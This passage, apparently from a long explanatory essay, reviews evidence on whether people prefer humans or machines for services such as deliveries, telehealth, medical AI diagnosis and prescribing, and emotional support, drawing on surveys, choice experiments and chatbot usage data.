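In the model, the first number divided by the second equals e^(2h). The ratio is 1 in the taste group, so h is zero, and about 4.5 in the habit group, so h is about 0.75. *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) gives a formula for turning this into an average effect on the next choice:

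habit effect = (e^(2h) − 1) × share who switch and switch back over three choices

About 10.2% of the habit group do this, so the effect is 3.5 × 10.2%, or about 36 percentage points, while the effect in the taste group is zero.

The simple version assumes that tastes, prices and waits stay the same across the four choices. If a student moves to a building that the robot serves better, her switch will look like habit. Dano and colleagues propose a method that allows for changing prices. Alibaba's users averaged about four deliveries each, so many probably have records long enough for Li and colleagues to try something similar.

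A simpler method is an experiment in which researchers randomly give newcomers either a human or a machine the first time, then let everyone choose freely. Lasting tastes would be about equal in the two groups, so a later difference in their choices would come from the first experience. The free rides reported in TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026) could serve this purpose if Zoox, another driverless taxi company, chose the recipients at random and tracked which service they paid for afterwards.

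Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran two experiments of this kind. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, largely at random and regardless of their answer. Afterwards, participants said which they would choose next time. In the final sample of 944 people, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

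The human conversations seem to have changed more minds than the AI ones, although Shi and colleagues emphasise the shift towards AI. Before the chat, 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group wanted the AI. Afterwards, that share rose by about two percentage points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group, where participants found their partners less judgmental than they had expected. People who had originally asked for a human were more likely to choose the AI next time if they had been given it.

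Participants said what they would choose in the future only minutes after the chat, and the human was an untrained stranger. Some participants may also have doubted that the stranger was real. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) promised participants that there was no deception, yet only 64% of those advised by a human believed it. If the same happened in these experiments, they probably understate the effect of talking to a person.

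Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a longer trial, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics, but went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned impersonal ones. Daily use alone was evidently not enough to raise the share. People may have needed to learn what the AI was like to talk to about personal issues, which is different from forming a habit. More than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled are missing from the results, and those who disliked the chats may have been more likely to drop out.

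Repeated use can also make a machine less appealing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long study of an AI that tried to build a relationship with its users. Users found it 11 percentage points more engaging than a more distant version in the first conversation, but its appeal declined with continued use, which a single-conversation experiment would have missed.

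## Telehealth and medical advice from machines

When a service removes human contact, patients can lose more than taxi passengers, who may miss little more than small talk with the driver. Medicine can remove this contact in two stages. In a video appointment, the patient still talks to a doctor but no longer shares a room with one. When an AI diagnoses a rash from a photo, the patient may not deal with a doctor at all.

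The growth of telehealth, meaning care by video or phone, is weak evidence that patients will accept medical AI. Someone who is happy to see her doctor on a screen might still care a great deal about having a human doctor.

### What patients say about video visits

Predmore, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Patient Preferences for Telehealth in Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Health Care*, asked 2,080 US adults to imagine a non-emergency problem that their doctor said she could handle either in person or by video. Just over half (53%) chose an in-person visit, 21% chose video, and the other 26% had no preference or didn't know.

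The survey then tested how firm these preferences were. People who had chosen one kind of visit could keep it for $30 or take the other kind for $10.

| First choice | Kept it for $20 more | Switched | No preference or didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 49.8% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Video | 18.9% | 61.7% | 19.1% |

More people preferred in-person visits than video visits, and their preference was firmer. Among people with a preference, 72% chose the in-person visit at equal prices. If the in-person visit cost $20 more, about 44% would still choose it, assuming everyone who had chosen video stayed with video. In the logit model, those two shares give a premium of about $16 for seeing the doctor in person. The premium falls to about $10 if the calculation includes people with no preference, who would presumably take whichever visit was cheaper.

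This $16 premium is for presence rather than for a human, since both visits involve a human clinician. The answers were hypothetical, which probably inflates the premium. But an in-person visit usually means travelling, and respondents who counted that must have valued being seen in person at more than $16.

Predmore and colleagues suggest that some people may doubt that a clinician can do as much by video, which is a matter of outcome value, while others may value the rapport or ritual of visiting in person, which is a matter of process value. The survey can't separate these two reasons.

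People who had a video visit during the pandemic were more likely to prefer video (31%, compared with 12% of those who hadn't). As with Waymo's riders, people who like the idea are more likely to have tried it. But many patients first used telehealth in 2020 because they had little choice, so this group probably includes more reluctant users than Waymo's does. Among those who had a video visit, 44% still preferred to go in person.

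### Where telehealth lasted

Most care has gone back to the clinic. The American Hospital Association's *5 Key Telehealth Insights* (2026) cites figures from the medical-records company Epic showing that telehealth fell from slightly more than 8% of primary care visits in July 2022 to just under 6% in October 2025. Occasional use is more common. According to FAIR Health (2026), 18.4% of commercially insured US patients had a telehealth claim in the first quarter of 2026, but telehealth made up only 5.5% of claim lines.

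Mental health care is the main exception. In December 2025, 28.2% of mental health visits in Epic's data were remote, compared with 11.4% in endocrinology, 9.4% in obstetrics and 2.3% in urgent care. The mental health share is falling. It was 37% in 2023, according to mHealthIntelligence's *Telehealth Use Remains High in Mental Health, Infectious Disease Care*, and almost a third in early 2025, according to Epic Research's *Telehealth Utilization Has Stabilized, Mental Health Departments Continue to See Highest Rates* (2025).

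Insurance and survey data give higher figures, partly because they cover earlier years. *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) examined claims from 9.5 million people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Telehealth's share of outpatient mental health claims rose from 2.1% before the pandemic to 54.4% in 2020, then averaged 42.9% from 2021 to 2023. HealthDay (2026) reports a national survey from the same three years in which more than 45% of visits for mental health conditions were remote, compared with 3.3% of other visits.

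Psychiatry, the most conversational specialty, kept the highest share of remote care, while in-person care recovered most where clinicians need to touch or examine the patient. *New data details how telehealth use varies by physician specialty* (Henry, 2025) describes a 2024 survey of doctors in which 68.2% of psychiatrists conducted more than a fifth of their weekly visits remotely, compared with 4.7% of orthopaedic surgeons and 1.8% of eye doctors. If patients mainly wanted to be in a room with a sympathetic person, therapy should have been among the first services to return to the clinic. Much of the demand for presence therefore seems to come from its outcome value.

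But patients did not make all of these choices. Among the specialists in *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*, who took up telehealth during the pandemic, about a quarter conducted 99% to 100% of their visits remotely in 2021. Patients of these specialists had to find someone else if they wanted to go in person. Hailu, Huskamp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Characteristics of Mental Health Specialists Who Shifted Their Practice Entirely to Telemedicine* that some specialists may have gone fully remote to avoid commuting and the cost of a clinic. A RAND study covered by Healthcare Dive found that 80% of people in individual therapy had had remote sessions in the past year and 42% in-person ones, and that many patients wanted the choice of going in person.

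*Determinants of experience & satisfaction in telehealth psychiatry during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that among patients already using remote psychiatry, 45% preferred to stay remote after the pandemic and 42% preferred in-person care. Remote care's clearest advantage was easier scheduling. Patients most often said the two were equivalent for establishing a personal connection. Many of these patients can do without seeing a psychiatrist in person, though they don't seem to dislike it.

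Limited supply probably also explains why rural patients use telehealth less, even though they often have further to travel. The American Hospital Association puts telehealth at over 6% of primary care visits in metropolitan areas and under 4% in small towns. In Predmore and colleagues' survey, 22% of people in cities preferred video, compared with 18% in small towns and rural areas, a difference that could be due to chance. Rural patients may have slower internet connections or doctors who don't offer video.

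### How a discrete choice experiment works

There is no comparable record of patients choosing between a doctor and an AI, so researchers mostly rely on hypothetical choices. Their main tool is the *discrete choice experiment*, in which people repeatedly choose between options that differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues' survey of job seekers worked in much the same way.

Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, ran a discrete choice experiment with 802 Australians aged 40 to 74. They varied six features of a screening programme: the AI's role, its accuracy compared with radiologists, its owner, how well its training data represent women, the use of patients' data, and the wait for results. Each feature had three or four versions. In one version of the AI's role, two specialists read every scan and could see the AI's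 results. In the others, the AI replaced one specialist, sorted the scans so that specialists checked all but those at very low risk, or worked alone.

These versions combine into 1,296 possible programmes, far too many to ask about, so software selected 32 pairs that would give the most information about each feature. Each participant said which programme she preferred in eight of the pairs and answered two extra questions to check that she was answering carefully.

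Pearce and colleagues then estimated a logit model, which gives each feature a coefficient for how much it adds to or subtracts from a programme's appeal. Dividing that coefficient by the coefficient for one day of waiting converts it into days of waiting. The table compares each feature with a baseline programme that uses two specialists and an AI owned by the Australian government.

| Feature | Coefficient | Equivalent wait |
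|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one specialist | −0.300 | 10 days |
| AI sorts the scans first | −0.628 | 21 days |
| AI works alone | −1.153 | 39 days |
| International company owns the AI | −0.840 | 28 days |
| One more day of waiting | −0.030 | 1 day |

The human premium for two specialists over an AI working alone is therefore 39 days. The model predicts that 76% of women would choose the programme with specialists if the two programmes were otherwise identical. Results in Australia already arrive in about two weeks, so even instant results from an AI would not save enough time to make up the difference.

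Better accuracy would help more. If the AI working alone delivered results in 2 days instead of 14 and was more accurate than every radiologist, while the AI assisting the specialists was more accurate than only 75% of them, the specialists' share would drop to 56%.

Part of the 39-day premium probably reflects an expectation of better results. The experiment specified the accuracy of the AI but not of the whole programme, and women could reasonably expect two specialists with an AI to catch cancers that the same AI would miss on its own. The premium also has little to do with human attention, because women having a mammogram don't usually meet the people who read it. They seem to have wanted human judgement or oversight rather than company or comfort.

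Women's preferences also varied widely around the average. Pearce and colleagues' model sorted the women into three groups. About 40% cared mainly about accuracy, and their coefficients imply a premium of only about two days, which could be due to chance. Another 42% strongly opposed an AI working alone, with an implied premium of about 106 days. The remaining 18% objected most to foreign ownership, but the estimates for this group also imply that they preferred a less accurate AI. That is hard to believe, so the group's other estimates may also be unreliable.

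About a quarter of participants gave a different answer when the survey repeated a question. More importantly, 12% said they would not take part in any of the AI programmes they had picked. Yet Pearce and colleagues note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in breast screening. Women who join a trial may be more open to AI than most, but the low dropout rate suggests that refusing a programme in a survey is easier than skipping a mammogram.

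*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of this kind, some of which included clinicians. Effectiveness mattered most in 17 of the 30 situations the studies covered. None of the studies compared people's answers with what those people later did.

The results also depend on the range of values researchers test for each feature. In one Chinese experiment, accuracy varied from 60% to 100% but the time to a diagnosis varied only from 0 to 30 minutes, so accuracy was likely to look more important. Estimates of how much more people would pay for human involvement vary widely. In Zhang and colleagues' review, tuberculosis patients in China would pay about $3 more for an AI with a doctor than for an AI alone, while Australians would pay $79 more for an AI that assisted with radiation therapy instead of acting on its own. The stakes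 and incomes differ too much to generalize from either figure.

### Losing the room and losing the doctor

*Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Screening* (Jagemann, Wensing and colleagues, 2024) compared an in-person doctor, a remote doctor and an AI in one experiment. In 12 questions, 126 people in Germany chose among three skin cancer screening options that differed in provider, cost and wait. Because cost varied, the results can be used to estimate how much more people would pay for one type of provider than another. The preference scores were 0.21 for an in-person doctor, 0.005 for a remote doctor and −0.15 for an AI.

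Raising the cost from nothing to €40 lowered an option's score by 0.33, or about 0.008 per euro. At that rate, participants valued seeing a doctor in person rather than remotely at about €25, slightly more than the roughly €19 they placed on having a remote doctor instead of an AI.

Respondents may have valued presence unusually highly here because skin cancer screening in Germany involves a full-body examination, which is awkward over video. The €19 is closer to a true human premium, but respondents were not told how accurate each provider was, and some presumably assumed the doctor was better. Jagemann and colleagues also had a small sample, recruited through WhatsApp and Instagram, and half of the participants were 29 or younger.

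### Why patients resist medical AI

The best-known explanation comes from *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019). In the first experiment, the researchers offered people a free stress diagnosis. According to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 40% enrolled when a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although both groups saw the same accuracy figures.

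Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to the patient. Their later experiments fit this explanation. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a human's decision. Jagemann and colleagues' results also fit, since a personalised AI closed more than half of the gap between an ordinary AI and a remote doctor.

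A patient who fears that a machine will miss her unusual symptoms is worried about the quality of her care. She may want a human so that she gets a correct diagnosis, and she could change her mind if the machine asked good questions about her history.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, drew a different conclusion from the same 2019 data. In three of the experiments, people rated their preference between two providers on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference. When the AI was more accurate than the human, average ratings ranged from 4.6 to 6.0 in the AI's favour. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI, only that people prefer a human when everything else is equal. The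 two sides largely agree on the facts. In the logit model, the preference for a human (d) was positive, but a large enough advantage in accuracy outweighed it.

People in more recent experiments also resisted AI, even when it assisted a doctor instead of replacing one. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor based on a description. Their willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points when the description didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used AI for administration and 3.15 when she used it to choose treatments. They also thought the doctor was less competent when she used AI. *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* describes a similar experiment with 1,762 people, who were less inclined to seek help from a doctor who used AI such as ChatGPT.

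These results are hard to reconcile with Longoni and colleagues' finding that resistance to medical AI disappears when the AI only supports a human. People may take a doctor's use of ChatGPT as a sign that she needs help. If so, the label lowers their opinion of her skill, and its effect should shrink as they come to expect doctors to use AI.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured the value of a doctor when an AI is already involved. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having an AI diagnose a rash from a photograph and to choose between six pairs of visits, all at the same price. The presence of a clinician raised the probability that people chose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. The AI's performance had these effects, compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner:

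| AI's performance | Increase in probability of choosing the visit |
|---|---|
| Same as a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| Same as a specialist | 24.8 points |
| Better than a specialist | 32.5 points |

Improving a poor AI to the level of a general practitioner added about as many points as adding a clinician. Improving it further, to better than a specialist, added only 13.4 points, less than the clinician did. So if AI is already as good as a general practitioner, further improvement may not fully make up for the loss of the human for the average patient. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added 11.1 points, so patients may also value a clinician partly for the reassurance that someone has checked the AI.

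Few experiments have let real patients choose. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use* reports that patients preparing for surgery preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to a more accurate AI. But the study's text and one of its figures label the two options in opposite ways, so it would be unwise to rely on the result.

People often like an AI's written reply when they compare it directly with a doctor's. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review, describes a 2023 study in which evaluators chose the chatbot's answers to medical questions 78.6% of the time. The evaluators were judging written replies, though, not deciding who should treat them.

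Resistance is also stronger in medicine than in some other services. The Korean study *Understanding the Impact of Perceived Empathy on Consumer Preferences* (2024) found that people favoured humans for medical services and AI for financial ones, and linked the difference to how important they thought empathy was in each. Wanting empathy is closer to process value than worrying about accuracy is, although patients may also think that an empathetic doctor listens better and so makes fewer mistakes.

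### Asking a chatbot first

Many people already ask AI about their health. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* cites a survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a US health research organisation, in which 17% of adults, and 25% of those under 30, used chatbots for health information at least monthly. The survey was more than a year old when the article appeared, and the share has probably grown since.

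This behaviour doesn't contradict the experiments, because a chatbot is usually free and answers immediately. Adding up Jagemann and colleagues' scores for provider, cost and wait shows how much those advantages can matter.

| Option | Cost | Wait | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person doctor | Free | None | 0.46 |
| In-person doctor | Free | 4 weeks | 0.18 |
| AI | Free | None | 0.10 |
| In-person doctor | €25 | 4 weeks | 0.00 |

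If the waits were equal, people would pay about €44 to see a doctor instead of an AI. But the same people would, on average, choose a free, immediate AI over a doctor who costs €25 and has no appointments for four weeks. Someone with a question at midnight may not be able to see a doctor at all.

It is less clear whether chatbots replace visits or come before them. *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management* includes written comments from users. Of these users, 22 said that chatbots helped them understand their symptoms before seeking professional help, 19 said that a chatbot helped them decide whether to seek treatment and how urgent it was, and 23 said that chatbots should never replace a professional diagnosis. If someone stays home because of a chatbot's advice, the chatbot has replaced a visit, even if she would not describe it that way. Chatbots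 could also lead to more visits by alarming people about harmless symptoms.

Counting visits would be more informative than asking users. McBain and colleagues found that total mental health claims were only about 4% higher after the pandemic than before it, even though telehealth had grown enormously. This suggests that remote sessions mostly replaced in-person ones. A health insurer could run a similar test by offering a medical chatbot to randomly chosen members and comparing how often they see a doctor with how often other members do.

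### Utah's prescribing pilot

A chatbot can suggest a treatment, but in most places patients still need a clinician to get a prescription. Utah regulators have begun to relax that requirement. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the state now lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Another company's AI could already renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

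The state decides how much the AI may do. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. Patients can't waive these limits, even if they would happily let the AI prescribe acne tablets or prescribe without a doctor's approval.

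How often AI prescribes therefore depends more on the rules than on patients' preferences. The pilot could still produce better evidence than the surveys if Utah published how many eligible patients used the AI instead of seeing a doctor, and the price and wait for each option. Data on the later patients would be the most informative, because no doctor has to approve their prescriptions in advance.

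## Emotional support from people and from AI

Comfort may depend on who gives it in a way that an acne prescription does not, because a grieving person may want somebody else to know about her loss and care about it. If process value matters in any service, it should matter in emotional support. Emotional support is also easier to study than most caring work, since researchers can offer a few sentences from a person or from an AI at the same price and speed.

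Researchers have asked people whether they would choose emotional support from a person or an AI, and how good they think each one's replies are. People often choose one source but rate the other's replies higher, and the choices themselves vary a lot between experiments.

### A free choice of who replies

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people chose repeatedly between a human and an AI. In the first, 152 adults imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. After each one, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", then received and rated a reply that really came from that source.

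Five undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o the AI ones, from the same instructions. The second study repeated the procedure with 196 students. The third, with 195 students, used stronger human replies, some from trained crisis responders and some from members of the public whose writing had impressed earlier raters. Half of its 16 situations were happy.

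In the fourth study, 148 adults each described six experiences from their own lives, three good and three bad, for which they would appreciate an empathetic response. For each experience, they chose whether a human or an AI would respond, knowing they would later get real replies to two of the six. Wenger and colleagues randomly picked one experience for which the participant had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen the AI. A member of the public answered the first and ChatGPT answered the second. Participants read the replies in a second session, which opened about eight hours after the first session.

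| Study | Choices that went to the human | Participants who mostly chose the human | Participants who mostly chose the AI | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (online adults) | 57.1% | 61% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 2 (students) | 57.8% | 69% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 3 (students, better human replies) | 62.1% | 72% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 4 (online adults, own experiences) | 58.4% | 48% | 26% | 0.26 |

The ratings use a seven-point scale and measure overall quality in the first study and empathy in the others. The remaining participants chose each source equally often.

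People leaned towards humans but rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead shrank a great deal when skilled or carefully selected writers wrote the human replies, which suggests that much of the lead reflects how poorly most people write to strangers in distress.

Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with an extra 1.00 point of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. People seem to value effort more when it comes from a person, but the humans in these studies didn't seem to have put much effort into their replies.

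### How firm a 60/40 preference is

The fourth study nearly isolates d, the preference for a human when price and wait are equal. Both options were free, both replies arrived in the same later session, and participants knowingly chose between a human and an AI. A human share of 58.4% gives d = 0.34. If b is 0.1 per dollar, as in the earlier invented examples, the human premium would be about $3.40, and the range across all four studies would be about $2.90 to $4.90.

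Nobody varied the price, so the true premium could be much larger or smaller. But the preference for a human is weak. When students in Holthöwer and van Doorn's research collected ordinary products such as hand cream, 68% chose a human over a robot, which is a stronger preference than people showed when they wanted sympathy.

Nearly all the students in the second study apparently mixed the two sources and leaned slightly towards people. If every student had picked the human with a 57.8% chance each time, about 69% would have chosen the human in most trials, 14% would have split evenly, and 18% would have mostly chosen the AI. The actual figures were 69%, 14% and 16%. The adults in the first and fourth studies differed more from one another, but none of the averages came from a majority that insisted on people and a minority that insisted on AI.

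People may have mixed their choices partly out of curiosity. Someone who will get 20 replies can try both decks, but she might be much choosier about the one conversation she has on the night her father dies. The share who picked the human on their first trial would be better evidence of how people make a one-off choice like that.

The human option also lacked much of what people value in human support. In the first three studies, the writers knew nothing about the participants, so those who chose the human received a message from someone who had paid them no attention. In the fourth, a stranger read about the participant's life, yet the share of participants who chose the human was hardly higher than in the first study, which also recruited adults online. People may not value a stranger's attention much, although the two studies differed in other ways that could have hidden its effect.

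### Who finds the AI more empathetic

Participants in these four studies rated replies only from the source they had just picked, and they may have picked the AI when they expected it to do well. Shi and colleagues could examine this possibility because they assigned chat partners largely regardless of what participants had asked for.

The AI did better than the human stranger only among participants who had asked for the AI. Those who had wanted a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a human, but they did not find the conversation significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. Shi and colleagues also had a language model score the transcripts, and it rated the AI as equally empathetic towards both groups, so the difference seems to have come from the participants' expectations rather than from what the AI said.

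This makes Wenger and colleagues' result less paradoxical. They compared AI replies that people wanted with human replies that people wanted, and Shi and colleagues also found that AI did better in that comparison. Neither result means that someone who asks for a human would be happier with a chatbot.

### Why most people in another study chose the AI

In Shi and colleagues' first survey, 76% of participants initially asked for the AI, as did 70% and 63% in the two experiments that followed. A 70% share corresponds to a d of about −0.85, so this preference is in the opposite direction to the one Wenger and colleagues found, and stronger.

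The human option in Wenger and colleagues' study was a short written reply, and the participant had no further contact with the writer. Shi and colleagues instead offered a live chat, in which the other person could react to everything the participant said. They suggest that a conversation made the risk of judgement more noticeable, which would fit the earlier evidence on embarrassing errands.

Participants' expectations support this explanation. Those who chose the AI expected a human to be much more judgmental but only very slightly more supportive. Those who chose the human saw no difference in how judgmental the two would be, but expected a human to be far more supportive. Expected support was the strongest predictor of the choice, and expected judgment was nearly as strong.

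People who asked for a human and got one reported somewhat less emotional support than they had expected, while people who got the AI reported more than they had expected, whichever partner they had asked for. The human partners were untrained strangers with only five minutes, and may have been a poor substitute for the person people had in mind.

At the start of Shi and colleagues' month-long trial with OpenAI, 82% of participants said they would choose a human to talk to about personal issues, and 25% said they would choose AI. They answered separately about each, so some said yes to both. The question didn't specify a stranger, and many people probably thought of a friend, a partner or a therapist. A laboratory can't provide a participant's best friend, so a majority for "a human" in a survey and a majority for AI in a laboratory can both be accurate.

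### The same words under a different name

In the choice experiments, the source and the quality of the writing changed together. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, kept the writing constant to measure the effect of the label on its own. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described an emotional situation and received a reply written by an AI. The researchers told some participants that a human had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than the other participants did.

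The effect is modest. In the first study, it was 0.34 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). If you picked at random one person who thought a human had replied and one who thought an AI had, the first would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated that study with 272 people and a different AI model, and found a slightly larger effect (0.47 standard deviations). Both groups rated the replies highly, averaging about 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label.

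Whether people prefer a reply they believe a human wrote depends on what the reply offers. Psychologists distinguish understanding what someone feels (cognitive empathy) from sharing the feeling (affective empathy) and wanting to help (motivational empathy). The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* explains that when Rubin and colleagues prompted an AI to show understanding, labeling the reply as human or AI made almost no difference to how people rated it. When they prompted the AI to share the feeling or express concern, people rated the reply higher if they believed a human had written it. Zhao found the same pattern.

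That is some of the clearest evidence of process value in this field. "I'm heartbroken for you" is worth less if nobody is heartbroken, but an accurate account of why someone feels ashamed is useful whoever writes it. Rubin and colleagues also found that participants thought less of a reply presented as human when they suspected its author had used AI, although Zhao's study, which had a smaller sample, did not confirm this.

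Part of the label effect may come from a general distrust of AI. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which people read therapy transcripts from AI and from real therapists. Once they learned the true sources, they rated the therapists higher for both empathy and factual correctness. A machine's inability to feel is no reason to mark down its facts, so it may not explain the difference in correctness ratings.

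Two experiments on relationship advice seem at first to contradict Rubin and colleagues. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) collected 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They labelled the advice as written by a human or an AI, regardless of its true source. Readers preferred GPT-4's advice in both experiments. In the first, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect.

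But Festor and colleagues' averages suggest that the AI label had a small effect. Participants rated each text for overall quality and for the three kinds of empathy, which gives eight comparisons across human and AI writing, and the AI label received the lowest score in all eight. The researchers also used a stricter threshold for significance than most psychologists do. They excluded 288 people who could not recall which label they had seen, so the label was evidently easy to overlook.

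The second experiment, with 500 people, made the label more obvious. This time, labelling advice as AI-written lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.31 points on a five-point scale and ratings of shared feeling by 0.33. Advice actually written by an AI scored 0.59 points higher on overall quality, with no significant difference in shared feeling. These figures imply that honestly labelled AI advice would score roughly 0.28 points higher than honestly labelled human advice on quality and roughly 0.33 lower on shared feeling. The readers were judging advice to someone else, though, and might care more about shared feeling if the break-up were their own.

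*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes another experiment, in which people felt more heard by AI-written replies but less heard by any reply labelled as AI. When the labels were accurate, the two effects cancelled out, and people felt equally heard by AI and human replies.

The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people find AI replies more empathetic than human ones, that labeling the replies as AI-written lowers those ratings, and that people still prefer humans. Shi and colleagues' results conflict with the last conclusion, since most of their participants chose AI. The review is not independent of the main studies, because each of its four authors helped write at least one of them. Goldenberg worked on both Shi and colleagues' paper and Rubin and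 colleagues'.

High ratings for single replies may not last through a long series of conversations. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared 3,265 AI replies with 1,290 human ones and found that 83% to 90% of the AI replies followed a single template, a sequence of moves such as validating a feeling and paraphrasing it. Human replies varied more. A reader may find one such AI reply very thoughtful but will probably start to notice the pattern after reading one every evening.

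### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also asked people to choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. According to Nautilus, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human reply, and the other 60% preferred the chatbot's immediate reply. The university's press release, which appears in Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, mentions waits of days or weeks instead.

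If the Nautilus figures are right, most people did not wait for the human, which is easy to miss in headlines about the value of human empathy. The two-year figure is also hard to take literally. Suppose 60% would choose the human if neither reply involved a wait, and 40% still would if the human took two years. The logit model then implies that the typical person would wait a year for a few kind sentences from a stranger. Few people would wait that long for a reply about last week's argument. Participants who chose to wait were probably expressing how strongly they feel about human contact, much as survey respondents do when they name a price they will never have to pay.

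People who chose to wait for a human said they expected that person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and relieve their loneliness. Those who chose the AI mostly said they wanted a quick answer or were curious. Some participants chose to wait for a human to read about their experience even though they would get no reply. They were choosing almost entirely for process value, because they would get no advice or comforting words. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary does not give the number of people who made this choice.

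### How many people turn to chatbots

Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of people use AI for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of US adults. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites higher figures for adults, and Festor and colleagues cite surveys of American teenagers and the British public.

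Companies' records of what people type give much smaller numbers. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises OpenAI's 2025 analysis of its own chatbot. ForkLog reports a similar analysis of 4.5 million conversations by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic has since examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026.

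| Who or what | Use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% of people | Pew Research Center |
| US adults, 2026 | Companionship | 4% of people | Pew Research Center |
| US adults | Emotional support or mental health advice | Nearly 25% of people | Association for Psychological Science |
| US adolescents | Emotional support or mental health advice | 13% of people | Association for Psychological Science |
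| US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Regular conversation partner | 52% of people | Festor and colleagues |
| UK public | Emotional support | About 33% of people | Festor and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages | United Nations University |
| Claude, 2025 | Emotional support and personal advice | 2.9% of conversations | ForkLog |
| Claude, 2026 | Guidance on what to do in one's own life | About 6% of conversations | Anthropic |

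The gap exists mainly because surveys count people, while logs count messages or conversations. Suppose that 1,000 people each send a chatbot 100 messages a month, and 100 of them send 20 messages each about their feelings. A survey would accurately show that 10% of people use it for emotional support, even though only 2% of the messages in the logs concern it. A small share can still be a very large number of messages, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is about 48 million.

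The logs also leave out AI companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer friendship or romance and have tens of millions of monthly users, according to Shi and colleagues. Some users of general chatbots may not think of a late-night conversation about work as emotional support, so they would not report it in a survey.

Wording explains much of the remaining difference between the figures. Asking teenagers whether they regularly chat with an AI gives a much higher figure than asking whether they use it for mental health advice. For the 6% in the latest Claude data, Anthropic counted requests for guidance on anything from money to careers, so the figure isn't evidence that emotional use has doubled since 2025. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, 12% of those requests concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

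### What users would otherwise have had

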